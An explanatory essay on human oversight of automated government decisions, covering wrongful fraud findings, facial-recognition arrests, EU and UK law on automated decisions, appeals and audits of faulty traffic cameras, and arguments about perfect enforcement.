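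The figures also cover only people whom the agency found guilty. If staff cleared many innocent claimants, those cases would not appear in the table, and the error rates would understate the benefit of human involvement. Staff still failed to protect the 9,900 people they helped to accuse wrongly. "Some human involvement" could mean anything from an investigation to a brief look at the file.

An error here means the fraud finding was wrong. Some claimants may have received too much money through an honest mistake, and the agency could recover that money without calling it fraud. Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two databases is weak evidence of intent.

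The state eventually paid for some of the harm. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists a $20 million outcome in *Bauserman v. Michigan UIA* and describes a separate case against the system's suppliers as ongoing.

### Facial recognition matches that were supposed to be leads

American police often treat a facial recognition match as a lead, which can start an investigation but does not justify an arrest. This rule is sensible if the police then look for other evidence, but in several cases they looked for someone to confirm the match instead.

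In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had compared a poor image from the shop's security video with a large collection of photographs and returned the picture from his old driving licence. The report on the match carried a warning that the match was only an investigative lead. A detective put the picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft itself. She chose Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

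When facial recognition software has picked out a suspect in a shop theft, a line-up adds very little information. The software searches for the people who look most like the image, so an innocent person it selects will probably resemble the thief. A witness who then picks him out of a line-up has noticed the same resemblance. Phone records that place him near the shop, for example, would be independent evidence.

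Detroit police made a similar mistake in 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a match and a line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. That should have made the officers doubt the match, and they had time to consider it before the arrest.

In January 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after facial recognition matches without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. It counted at least eight wrongful arrests. The real number is probably higher, because many departments don't record or disclose their use of the software. No one can calculate an error rate without knowing how many searches the police ran.

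Under Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams, police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition match, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent evidence first. This rule is more useful than telling officers to be careful, because a supervisor or judge can ask what the other evidence is.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green argues that requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies with research on how people use automated advice. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, so the policies make faulty systems look legitimate and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person who approved the result.

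According to a public register of algorithms, the benefits tool Avola supports caseworkers, who have the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls that assurance "comforting but shaky", because caseworkers may regard the output as objective or feel pressure from their managers to accept it. A claimant who reads the register can't tell whether caseworkers ever disagree with the tool.

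One reply is that abolishing review wouldn't stop agencies from using the software. Robodebt went ahead with most of the staff removed from the process. Another is that the first step in Green's argument is too general, because Allegheny's call workers did resist wrong scores. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes a middle position, treating human oversight as one layer of a larger system for managing risk and accepting that it can't address every risk.

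These replies show that review can be worthwhile, but not that an agency may rely on it without evidence that it works. Suppose a system produces 10,000 false positives a year and its reviewers catch 60%. The agency still has to justify 4,000 wrongful decisions, and it can't do that by pointing out that it has reviewers. Green proposes that agencies show that the system is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, then obtain public approval before using it. Requiring evidence seems right for any system that can take away someone's income or liberty, but requiring public approval for every minor camera upgrade would probably be more trouble than it was worth.

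### What counts as an officer's decision in Florida

Courts have to decide how much a person must do for a decision to count legally as their own. In *City of Hollywood v. Arem* (2014), a Florida appeals court reviewed a red-light camera programme. The camera company screened the images and sent the city only those it thought showed violations. An officer clicked "accept", and the company's system then produced a citation with the officer's electronic signature. The court held that the city had unlawfully given the company power to decide who had broken the law.

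In *Jimenez v. State* (2018), the Florida Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement in the city of Aventura. State law allowed a city's agent to review images before an officer issued a citation. So the company could sort the images under the city's written guidelines, as long as an officer decided whether there was probable cause (sufficient grounds to charge the owner).

*Jimenez* is the more practical ruling, because the company's sorting leaves officers more time for the remaining cases. But the ruling covers only who decides and sets no minimum standard of care for the decision. The lower court was reasonably suspicious of the click, even if it was wrong to object to the sorting.

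### European limits on automated decisions

European law has long restricted automated decisions. A French law of 1978 said that court decisions involving an assessment of human behaviour could not rest solely on automated processing. The European Union now has a broader rule in Article 22 of its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three conditions for the rule to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a social benefit meets the last condition. Police work falls under a separate directive with a similar rule.

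Article 22 allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. German tax assessments rely on authorisation by law. For decisions under a contract or by consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result.

An agency can't escape the rule by adding a reviewer who approves everything. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 say that human involvement must be more than a token review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. These requirements cover most of what makes a review meaningful, but they don't include giving the reviewer enough time.

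In the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to an earlier step. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculated scores that banks used in deciding whether to lend. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office that nearly always stops payments when a fraud score is high, even if an official signs the letter.

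The data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. A right that people have to claim would protect fewer of them, because many don't know that a machine made the decision. According to Rijo, the European Commission later tried to change the authorities' reading, but Rijo still described the article as a restriction on machine decisions in October 2026.

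The Court of Justice set stricter conditions for using airline passenger data in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). EU countries compare passengers' booking details with databases and with criteria meant to identify terrorists and serious criminals. The law requires a person to review every match individually before the authorities act on it. The court noted that in 2018 and 2019, reviewers found at least five in every six matches to be wrong.

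The court said that reviewers need clear, precise and objective criteria, and that authorities must prefer the result of the human review to the machine's. It also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria without human intervention, partly because reviewers might be unable to understand why the system had selected someone. The high rejection rate suggests that reviewers use this legally required override. It also means that the system selected most people by mistake.

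### The AI Act and its delay

According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Article 22 seems to require a person to take part in the decision, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. These include many systems used in policing, public benefits, migration and the courts. Someone who monitors a system and can intervene may protect people better than someone who formally approves each result.

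*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* lists what overseers must be able to do under Article 14: understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. In draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, the European Commission added that a high-risk system remains high-risk if the person added to the process can't overturn its output.

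When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two qualified people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control if it would be disproportionate. A second person would have been little help to Robert Williams, because the security contractor also thought he looked like the thief.

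Telling reviewers about automation bias is easier than preventing it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts most of the duty on the companies that provide AI systems, although the bias also depends on the setting in which people use them. A provider can display a warning, but only the agency using the system can give its staff more than 10 seconds per case. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a checklist, with questions such as whether a person remains in control of individual decisions and whether overseers have enough training. An agency could answer yes to both without knowing how many errors its reviewers catch.

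None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as benefits and policing, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in products such as machinery start in August 2028. Until the duties apply, people affected by an automated public decision in the EU rely mainly on data protection law and national rules.

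### Britain's move from prior review to later review

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced it. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been allowed to make most significant decisions by machine, provided they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

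The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. This is a better test than whether a person appears somewhere in the process. But ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so a future government could weaken the test without a new Act.

The Act also lets police withhold information about an automated decision from a suspect if sharing it would obstruct an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The reconsideration is useful because a suspect who doesn't know about a decision can't ask for a review.

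*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes British law on AI as "patchy and confused". It calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, and warns that people often don't know when AI is affecting them. For most civil decisions, the 2025 Act provides for human review after the machine's decision, and the person affected has to ask for it.

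## Appeals, audits and the power to stop a system

Britain's new rule relies on the argument that a machine may act first as long as a person can correct it later. Most people accept most routine decisions, so reviewing only the disputed ones saves a great deal of work. The person affected also often knows things that aren't in the file.

The argument has four premises: people learn of the decision in time, they understand it well enough to see what is wrong, they can afford to contest it, and if they win, they get back what they lost. If any of these is false, a wrongful decision stands, at least in part. The table shows invented figures for 1,000 people who each receive a wrongful fine.

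| Step | Share who get this far from the step before | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a wrongful fine | | 1,000 |
| Learn of it in time | 90% | 900 |
| Realise that it is wrong | 60% | 540 |
| Contest it | 40% | 216 |
| Win | 80% | 173 |

In this example, 827 of the wrongful fines stand, even though the appeal body gets four out of five cases right. A perfect appeal body would correct only 43 more.

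### How often people contest automated decisions

Owners in New York contested 3.7% of red-light notices, and judges dismissed 13% of the contested notices they had decided. If the remaining cases go the same way, about 0.5% of all notices will end in dismissal. Nobody knows how many of the uncontested notices were wrong, but if even 2% were, those wrong notices would outnumber the dismissed ones by about four to one.

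Copyright claims on YouTube follow a similar pattern on a much larger scale. YouTube's Content ID software compares uploaded videos with material that copyright owners have registered, and it can block a video or redirect its advertising income. By YouTube's count, the system produced more than 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed about 0.5% of them and won 60% of those disputes. These figures don't give the system's error rate, because undisputed claims can also be wrong. A critic could still point out that the system loses most of its disputes, and YouTube could reply that 99.7% of its claims stand.

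Far more errors can go unnoticed in benefit decisions. When Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed some of its own fraud findings, it found that about 70% of them were wrong, even though claimants had been able to appeal. A high reversal rate is also hard to interpret when few people appeal, as in Australian aged care.

### The cost of answering an accusation

The state can use software to accuse someone at almost no cost, while the person may need hours to answer. Suppose an agency issues 100,000 fines a year and 2% are wrong. Each of the 2,000 innocent people needs four hours to find evidence, fill in forms and attend a hearing. If they all contest their fines, they spend a total of 8,000 hours, which is more hours than four full-time employees work in a year.

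An extra minute of checking on every fine would take the agency about 1,700 hours. If this prevented half the errors, it would save the public 4,000 hours. The check is worthwhile, but the agency would do the work and get little of the benefit. In practice, many innocent people will decide that a small fine isn't worth four hours of their time, so the agency will also keep their money.

At the 2013 conference session on the speeding programs, an audience member complained that automatic copyright takedowns often remove legitimate videos. Harry Surden replied that appealing should be just as easy as the takedown, Robohub reports. For a traffic fine, the notice could link to a page with the photographs and a box for the driver's explanation. Sending the explanation would suspend the penalty until an official had looked at the case again.

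Guilty drivers would use the link too, but the state could easily afford to handle the objections. If drivers objected to 30% of the 114,000 phone and seatbelt fines Queensland issued in 2024, and each objection took ten minutes, officials would need 5,700 hours, or three or four full-time employees. Queensland's traffic cameras of all kinds brought in A$445.2 million in 2024–25 and cost A$138.6 million to run, according to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Appendix 3*.

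The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, comes close to Surden's proposal. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, the user generally has at least six months to complain electronically and free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and the platform can't fully automate them. Users can also take the dispute to an independent body. Its decision isn't binding, but if the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses.

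The Act doesn't cover traffic fines or benefits, but its approach would suit them well. It lets software handle the many initial decisions and requires human effort once somebody gives a reason to think the software was wrong. Making the loser pay also helps correct the imbalance. An agency could pay people a fixed sum for each appeal they win, which would compensate them for their time and give the agency a reason to make fewer mistakes. Someone outside the agency would have to decide the appeals, because its own officials could save money by rejecting good ones.

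### Queensland's double demerit points

Even a free and simple appeal is little use to people who can't tell that anything is wrong. In Queensland, a second seatbelt offence within a year normally brings double demerit points, but when the unbelted person is a passenger, the points double only if that passenger is under 16. Until November 2021, only police officers at the roadside enforced the seatbelt laws, and they could find out a passenger's age. Cameras then began enforcing the laws too, and the system doubled the points even though the cameras couldn't tell how old a passenger was.

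By the end of August 2023, this had affected 1,842 people. *Urgent review commissioned into Camera Detected Offence Program* (Bailey, 2023) gives the state's initial count, which included 121 drivers whose licences were suspended at the time and 505 who had already served a wrongful suspension. Another 868 had been placed on "good driving behaviour" periods or were still serving them.

The passengers were unbelted and the fines were correct. The Queensland Audit Office lists human review of the photographs among the programme's main safeguards, but a careful reviewer would have had no reason to reject these cases. A driver who contested the fine would rightly have lost. She could have found the error only if she knew that the passenger's age mattered and checked how the state had calculated her points.

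The camera fault went undetected through 626 licence suspensions, even though losing a licence is a strong reason to complain. The department found it through a routine analysis of trends, according to Barton in *Camera glitch leaves drivers incorrectly suspended*. An appeal is a check on whether one person's case was decided correctly, and each driver here saw only her own case.

### England's variable speed limits

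On some English motorways, the speed limit changes with the traffic. After a camera upgrade that began in 2019, the cameras occasionally switched to a new limit slightly later than the signs did. Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* gives the example of a driver doing 40 miles per hour when the limit rises from 40 to 50. If she speeds up to 50 as soon as the sign changes, a camera that still has the old limit records her as speeding.

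National Highways, the government-owned company that runs the motorways, has identified about 2,650 false activations since 2021, out of some 6 million. The police examine the evidence before deciding whether to prosecute, according to the government's guidance, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*. But if the evidence shows a car doing 50 and a limit of 40, an officer has no obvious reason to doubt it, and the driver may assume she misread the sign.

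Unlike Queensland's error, this one came to light because a driver challenged a speeding offence. The correction was still slow.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | National Highways first hears of a problem |
| 10 September 2025 | It tells the transport department about a fault on the M5 motorway |
| 13 October 2025 | Ministers learn that the fault is national |
| 17 October 2025 | National Highways has its supplier stop sending the data to the police |
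| 15 December 2025 | National Highways tells the public |
| 17 November 2026 | The government announces that the cameras will lose their official approval |

Auto Express reports that National Highways at first thought the problem was confined to one place on the M5. If false activations happened at a steady rate, there were about 400 more in the nine months before the data stopped. An official review by Tracey Westall found ten missed opportunities to deal with the problem. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026) quotes the review's criticisms, which include limited use of data and wrong assumptions about the cause and scale.

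A successful appeal should therefore cancel the penalty and lead to a second decision about whether the same cause could have affected anyone else. Somebody has to be responsible for making that second decision.

### What a random sample can establish

An audit can find errors that nobody has complained about, as long as the auditors choose the cases at random. Suppose they check 300 fines and find no errors. If 1% of all fines were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The auditors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. When a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 ÷ n.

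| Fines checked, with no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong fines this allows in 114,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,140 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 342 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 114 |

Queensland could still be issuing more than a thousand wrongful fines a year even if a sample of 300 cases contains no errors. Checking 3,000 cases at four and a half minutes each would take 225 hours, which is modest for a programme of this size.

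The auditors also have to check the whole decision, including the penalty. If Queensland issued phone and seatbelt fines at its 2024 rate throughout the 22 months of the demerit error, the error affected nearly 1% of those fines. A random sample of 300 would then have had about a 93% chance of including at least one affected driver. But the auditors would have noticed the error only if they had recalculated that driver's points from the statute. The transport department's weekly software checks are poorly suited to finding a mistake made after the photograph has been assessed.

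England's fault was much rarer, affecting about 1 activation in 2,260. A random sample of 300 would have had only a 12% chance of including an affected case. To raise this to 95%, auditors would have needed about 6,800 cases. It would have taken far less work to check activations recorded just after a speed limit changed, comparing the camera's data with a separate record of the signs. Random samples measure the overall error rate, but auditors should also check for errors where two systems exchange data or where software now answers a question that a person used to answer.

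Errors can also cluster in a few devices. *C&AG* (Cunningham, 2026) reports the Irish state auditor's finding that faults in two fixed cameras invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences. A small national sample could easily miss two cameras, so auditors should sample cases from every camera and software version.

Auditors need to sample cleared cases too. Drivers don't appeal when they wrongly escape a fine, so an agency that relies only on appeals will learn about its harsh errors but almost never about its lenient ones. It could make its record look better by fining only the most obvious offenders. In 2024, Queensland's software dismissed about 205.7 million assessments. If 1 in 10,000 of those was a missed offence, the software missed more than 20,000, but a sample of 300 would have a 97% chance of containing none. To show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, auditors would need a sample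 of 30,000 with no missed offences. Checking it at 10 seconds per photograph would take 83 hours.

### Who can stop a system, and when

An auditor who finds a serious fault needs someone to act on it. England had several ways to stop the penalties. National Highways could tell its supplier to stop sending data, and the police could drop cases. The Home Office, the interior ministry, could revoke the cameras' type approval, which a camera model needs before the police can use it to enforce speed limits. These powers were of little use while the information stayed inside National Highways.

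The power to suspend a system should belong to a public body that neither operates it nor receives its revenue. Courts and police forces should report confirmed errors directly to that body, so that it doesn't have to wait for the operator to admit that something is wrong.

The trigger for suspending the system should also be settled before it starts. A single confirmed error can be enough if its cause could affect other people, as a delay between signs and cameras could. Penalties of that kind should then stop until somebody knows how far the error extends. For isolated errors, such as a misread plate on a muddy car, the agency could set a maximum error rate and suspend the system if a random sample shows that it has probably exceeded that rate. A missed audit should count as a failed one, since the operator could otherwise avoid suspension by skipping audits.

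Stopping a speed enforcement system may let speeding drivers escape punishment. In *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network* (Lightwood), a transport minister explains that the government delayed announcing the problem because publicity might have weakened confidence in enforcement and affected how people drove. This concern is reasonable and may justify withholding which cameras are off, but it doesn't justify failing to tell people who have already been wrongly punished. The police could have written to the known victims privately.

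Ignoring only the activations within a minute of a change in the limit would have kept more of the cameras' benefits than a broad suspension, but it assumes that engineers had found the whole problem. *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026) reports that the government was still testing its solution in October 2026. The broad suspension looks wiser in hindsight, because further tests then revealed a possible second fault from the same upgrade. The Home Office decided to revoke approval for the camera model, which in effect made all 154 cameras unusable for catching speeding drivers, according to *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* (Jervis, 2026).

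### Correcting every case

When a fault affects many people, they shouldn't each have to appeal. The agency has the records and the software, so it can usually find the people affected much more easily than they can find the fault. After one such fault in England, the government told drivers to wait for the police to contact them, and promised to refund wrongful fines, remove points and correct prosecutions.

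The police went further with cases still in progress, cancelling them whether or not the fault had affected them. According to Irwin Mitchell, they cancelled more than 36,000 speed awareness courses, which drivers can take instead of accepting a fine and points. That is about 14 for every known false activation, so most of these drivers had probably been speeding. Cancelling the cases was still defensible, since the police would otherwise have had to rely on evidence they knew was doubtful.

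Queensland began with the most serious cases, the 121 drivers whose licences were still suspended. Within days of announcing the fault, officials had contacted or tried to contact all of them, according to *Camera Detected Offence Program* (Bailey, 2023). But the state told these drivers not to drive while it took legal advice and reviewed their circumstances. A power to lift all the affected suspensions at once would have been better, except those of drivers who had also lost their licence for another reason.

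Some of the passengers may have been under 16, in which case double points would have been correct. The state was right to reverse the double points anyway, because it had no evidence of the passengers' ages. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Impact Analysis Statement* records that in 2026 the state proposed removing all demerit points for passenger seatbelt offences.

Money is the easiest loss to restore. South Australia's police withdrew 8,000 speeding fines worth A$4.7 million (Cedar News, *Technical issue leads SA Police to withdraw 8,000 speeding fines*, 2026) and can return most of what those drivers lost. But Queensland can't give 505 drivers back the months they spent without a licence, and some may have lost jobs. Points can also raise insurance premiums. English drivers whose premiums rose will receive details of how to contact National Highways (Lightwood,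 *Speed Limits*, 2026), so they still have to pursue that loss themselves. A fixed payment for each month of wrongful suspension would spare people from proving every expense, and those who lost more could claim more.

People also need a trustworthy account of what went wrong. The Department for Transport appointed Westall, one of its own non-executive directors, to lead England's review. Her report criticised National Highways harshly, but the department had itself known about the M5 fault for five weeks before the data stopped. Ames quotes a newspaper report that ministers held the review from July 2026 until they published it in November. An auditor from outside the department, with the right to publish directly, would have avoided both problems.

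### Can a second machine be the reviewer?

National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) describes an automated data check that is already part of England's remedy and is designed to prevent further wrongful prosecutions. Software suits this kind of review because it can compare every camera activation with other records, work that an official would find slow and tedious.

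The second machine must be able to reach a different result when the first is wrong. If it receives the same outdated speed limit as the camera, it will repeat the camera's mistake, however well it works. It needs a separate source, such as the sign's own log. Similarly, a better image-recognition program wouldn't have found Queensland's demerit error. A program that another team had written directly from the statute might have, because that team would have had to decide how to treat the passenger's age.

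Programs written by different people can still make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults were unrelated. Some problems are hard for everyone, and a mistake in the specification affects every program that follows it. Language models from different companies may also share mistakes, because they learn from much of the same text. An agency should test the two machines on the same cases, with known answers, and count how often both are wrong.

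The second machine's independence also depends on who controls it. If the agency can adjust it whenever it cancels more fines than the agency would like, the two machines will soon give the same results. Another public body should choose the second machine, control its settings and receive a record of every case where the two machines' results differ.

A language model could make appeals much cheaper by reading explanations in any language and replying within minutes. It would be safest to let the model cancel small penalties but require an official to consider any appeal it would reject. If 10,000 people appeal and the model cancels 2,400 clear mistakes, those people get an immediate answer and officials have 7,600 cases left. The model shouldn't waive penalties that people owe, because that is a matter of discretion, and officials should check a random sample of its cancellations. If drivers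 learn which stories get penalties cancelled, the share of wrongful cancellations in the sample will rise, and the agency can return that type of appeal to its staff.

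## Perfect enforcement and the case for keeping some inefficiency

Appeals and audits exist because machines and officials make mistakes. A process that made none could achieve perfect enforcement, which means detecting and penalising every breach of a rule, and it would never fine an innocent person. Some legal scholars think that even then the state should not enforce rules this completely. If they are right, accuracy alone does not justify leaving a machine unchecked.

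Smart meters in Fresno, California, record when each household uses water, which lets the city detect nearly every breach of its restrictions on outdoor watering. In a randomised experiment there, described in a Cato Institute brief (2023), automated enforcement raised the share of households fined from about 0.1% to 14%, and violations fell by 17%. Complaints rose more than tenfold, and the city abandoned the automated fines. Residents had tolerated the same rule when hardly anyone was fined for breaking it, though their complaints don't prove that the fines were unjust, since people also dislike paying fair ones.

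### Punishing every breach or preventing it

*Perfect Enforcement Of Law* (Mulligan, 2008) distinguishes perfect surveillance, perfect correction and perfect prevention. *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich, 2013) objects that Mulligan does not then consider the three separately, and argues that prevention needs its own analysis.

Rich uses the term "impossibility structure" for a measure that makes an offence impossible to commit. Rich's example is a government requirement that every car have a device that brakes at red lights. Cameras that catch every driver who crosses on red are different, because drivers learn that they shouldn't cross but still can. An impossibility structure applies to everyone, whether or not a court has found that they are likely to offend. A law requiring ignition interlocks in all new cars would therefore be an impossibility structure, while an order for one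 convicted drunk driver to install an interlock is an ordinary penalty.

| | Punishing every breach | Making breaches impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Does the harm still happen? | Yes, unless the threat of punishment deters people | Rarely |
| Who gets a penalty? | Every offender | Only people who get round the device |
| Can someone break the rule in an emergency? | Yes, and explain afterwards | Only if the device has a bypass |
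| Can a defendant challenge the law in court? | Yes, by contesting the penalty | Rarely, because there is nobody to prosecute |

Prevention has advantages. Nobody gets a criminal record, the police don't have to choose whom to stop, and the government collects no fines that might tempt it to catch more people. But prevention can also hide the law from the people it restricts. In *Law, liberty and technology*, Brownsword and Harel give the example of a supermarket trolley whose wheels lock to keep it on the premises. A shopper stopped this way hasn't been told that taking the trolley is wrong.

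In an early contribution to this debate, *Perfect Enforcement on Tomorrow's Internet*, Zittrain (2008) worried about "tethered appliances", products that their makers can still control after selling them, because a government could order the makers to block an illegal use everywhere at once. According to a post by the internet law research centre Stanford CIS (2010), Zittrain feared that perfect enforcement would lock in mistakes, discourage creativity and give governments too much power over citizens. Yet Zittrain also thought that few people would choose to tolerate murder if technology could prevent it. The objection to perfect enforcement must therefore depend on which law is being enforced.

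### The conservation principle

Hartzog and colleagues' conservation principle is meant to prevent perfect enforcement, among other harms. It concerns two features of traditional policing. The first is inefficiency: investigating and punishing people takes time and money, so the police can't pursue every case. The second is indeterminacy: the same recorded facts can lead to different outcomes, usually because a person decides. The argument runs roughly as follows:

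1. Legislators wrote many laws and penalties on the assumption that enforcement would be costly and patchy.
2. The cost limited how many people the state could watch and punish, and the people involved could make allowances for unusual cases.
3. Automating a step removes most of its cost and the human choice it involved.
4. Unless something replaces them, the law becomes harsher and more intrusive than anyone decided it should be.
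5. An agency that automates one step should therefore keep or add inefficiency and indeterminacy at another, generally in proportion.

Arithmetic supports the fourth premise. Suppose the police catch 1 speeding driver in 100 and the fine is $200. On average, each offence costs the driver $2. If a camera catches everyone, each offence costs $200, or 100 times as much, even though the law has not changed. Drivers would slow down, so they wouldn't pay 100 times as much in total. But at $200 a ticket, the strictest programs in the speeding experiment, which issued more than 500 tickets for one commute, would have charged the driver over $100,000.

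The first premise is weaker, because it is true of only some laws. It is plausible for speed limits, which police have long enforced with some tolerance, but not for murder, since no legislature would object if the police caught every murderer. Hartzog and colleagues describe the assumption of costly enforcement as likely, but they don't examine what legislators expected when they passed any particular law.

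The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone. If a law has become too harsh, the legislature could change it and leave the machine as it is. Defending the conservation principle therefore requires a further reason to prefer inefficient enforcement to a better law.

### Three ways to slow a system down

The first way is to keep people involved. People work more slowly than machines, which limits the number of cases, and they can notice circumstances that a sensor didn't record.

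The second is to limit what the system may do, even if the technology could do more. The article calls such limits "governors". American police must get authorisation before they tap a phone or attach a GPS tracker to a suspect's car. They could track far more cars than they do, but the law stops them. An agency could also cap the number of searches its staff can run or the hours its cameras operate.

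The third is to tolerate lawful steps people take to protect their privacy, such as encrypting their messages. Hartzog and colleagues advise lawmakers not to ban desirable measures of this kind, and to permit some explicitly. They contrast this with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that generally bans getting round the technical locks on copyrighted works.

Capacity limits seem the best of the three for controlling surveillance, because they protect everyone equally and a court can enforce them. Privacy measures mostly protect people with the time and knowledge to use them, including some serious offenders. These measures are worth protecting for other reasons, including free speech, but they are a poor way to decide who escapes a penalty.

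### An officer at the scene in Iowa City

Hartzog and colleagues normally want a human check after the automated step, but their practical example of the principle goes further. Iowa City drafted an ordinance that barred the city from using automatic traffic surveillance, licence plate readers or drones to enforce certain traffic laws unless an officer or parking attendant at the scene witnessed the violation and gave the driver the ticket on the spot.

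The ordinance would certainly have prevented perfect enforcement, because a camera that needs an officer beside it can't issue many more tickets than the officer could alone. But requiring an officer also removes most of the reason to buy the camera. New York's technicians can review photographs from hundreds of junctions without leaving the office, and they do so after the event, without time pressure.

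The requirement to hand over the ticket in person has a more serious drawback, because ticketing a moving car then requires a traffic stop. Iowa City's rule would have preserved the pretextual stops that Joh hoped automation would reduce. An agency that adds a person to the process therefore has to consider what else that person will be able to do.

### How much inefficiency is enough?

Under the conservation principle, inefficiency should be "in proportion" to the automation, but Hartzog and colleagues don't give a unit for measuring either. Three measures seem reasonable, and they give very different results.

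New York sent out 704,684 red-light camera notices in 2023. If a police officer would have needed 15 minutes to stop each driver and write a ticket, the city would have to add about 176,000 hours of work a year, or roughly 100 full-time employees, to keep the work per case at that level. If the aim is to punish no more people than the police did before the cameras, the city would probably have to discard most of the notices. If the aim is for a person to be able to change the result of each case, the technicians already meet it in part, because they must approve every notice before it goes out.

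The first measure is also easy to satisfy in a useless way. The city could make its technicians wait 15 minutes before clicking "approve", which would be slow and expensive but wouldn't help any driver. Long queues at a benefits office are inefficient too, and they mostly hurt the people who need the money.

The principle works better as a list of questions than as a formula. Before automating a step, an agency should find out what the cost and staff of the old process protected people from, then choose the cheapest reliable substitute. For example, a list of exempt plates could replace the judgement of officers who let ambulance drivers through on red, and a warrant requirement could replace the high costs that kept police from following people without a good reason.

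### A driver on the way to hospital

A driver who speeds to get someone to hospital may have a defence of necessity, but under patchy enforcement he will probably never need it. If the police catch 1 speeding driver in 100, they miss 99 in 100 of those on the way to hospital and the same share of those racing their friends. The drivers who escape are lucky, but they haven't been shown mercy, because nobody has considered their reasons. A driver who is caught on the way to hospital still has to explain himself to an officer or a court.

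Indeterminacy helps a driver who speeds to a hospital in an emergency, because someone can listen to him and cancel the fine. A camera that catches every speeding driver can be compatible with that. The fine arrives a week later, and he sends in the hospital admission record. But he has to know in advance that this will work, or the certainty of a fine might make him slow down when he shouldn't.

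Having a person review the machine's decision afterwards works for penalties, but it can fail when the machine prevents the act. If a device limits a car's speed and a passenger dies on the way to hospital, an appeal comes too late to help, so an exception to the limit has to be available during the journey.

### Breaking a law to change it

Hartzog and colleagues also want to leave room for civil disobedience. They cite Henry David Thoreau, Mahatma Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who broke laws they considered unjust. This kind of protest is impossible if nobody can break the law. Stanford CIS writes that, under such enforcement, Rosa Parks would never have reached the front of the bus and Thoreau's tax would have been taken directly from his pay.

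These examples are strong objections to prevention but much weaker ones to certain punishment. People who openly break a law in protest usually expect to be caught, and the arrest can be part of the message. Rich notes that several unjust American laws fell only after someone had been convicted under them. The Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage when Mildred and Richard Loving appealed their convictions, and Texas's ban on gay sex when John Lawrence and Tyron Garner appealed theirs. Perfect punishment would produce more such cases, as long as defendants could still reach a court.

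Guaranteed punishment is a much greater threat to people who break a bad law quietly than to those who break it openly. In *The Value of Breaking the Law*, Schneier gives the example of Minnesota, which had laws against sodomy until 2001 and legalised same-sex marriage in 2013. If the police had caught everyone who broke the sodomy laws from the start, few gay couples could have lived together long enough to change their neighbours' minds. The same argument applies to marijuana in Colorado and Washington, where voters legalised a drug that many of them had presumably tried.

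Fallon (2024) argues in *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement* that some illegality is necessary for law and morality to develop, and that procedural protections can't preserve it. This conclusion creates a problem for the conservation principle. In Minnesota in 1990, a careful human reviewer would have confirmed that a couple had broken the law, and an honest appeal court might have agreed. Only a limit on what the state may punish, or on where it may look, would have protected them.

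Some people draw the opposite lesson. Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement* sets out their argument that nobody has a right to do wrong, and that full enforcement would make bad laws so unpopular that legislators would have to fix them. On this view, patchy enforcement lets a bad law survive because most people never feel its effects.

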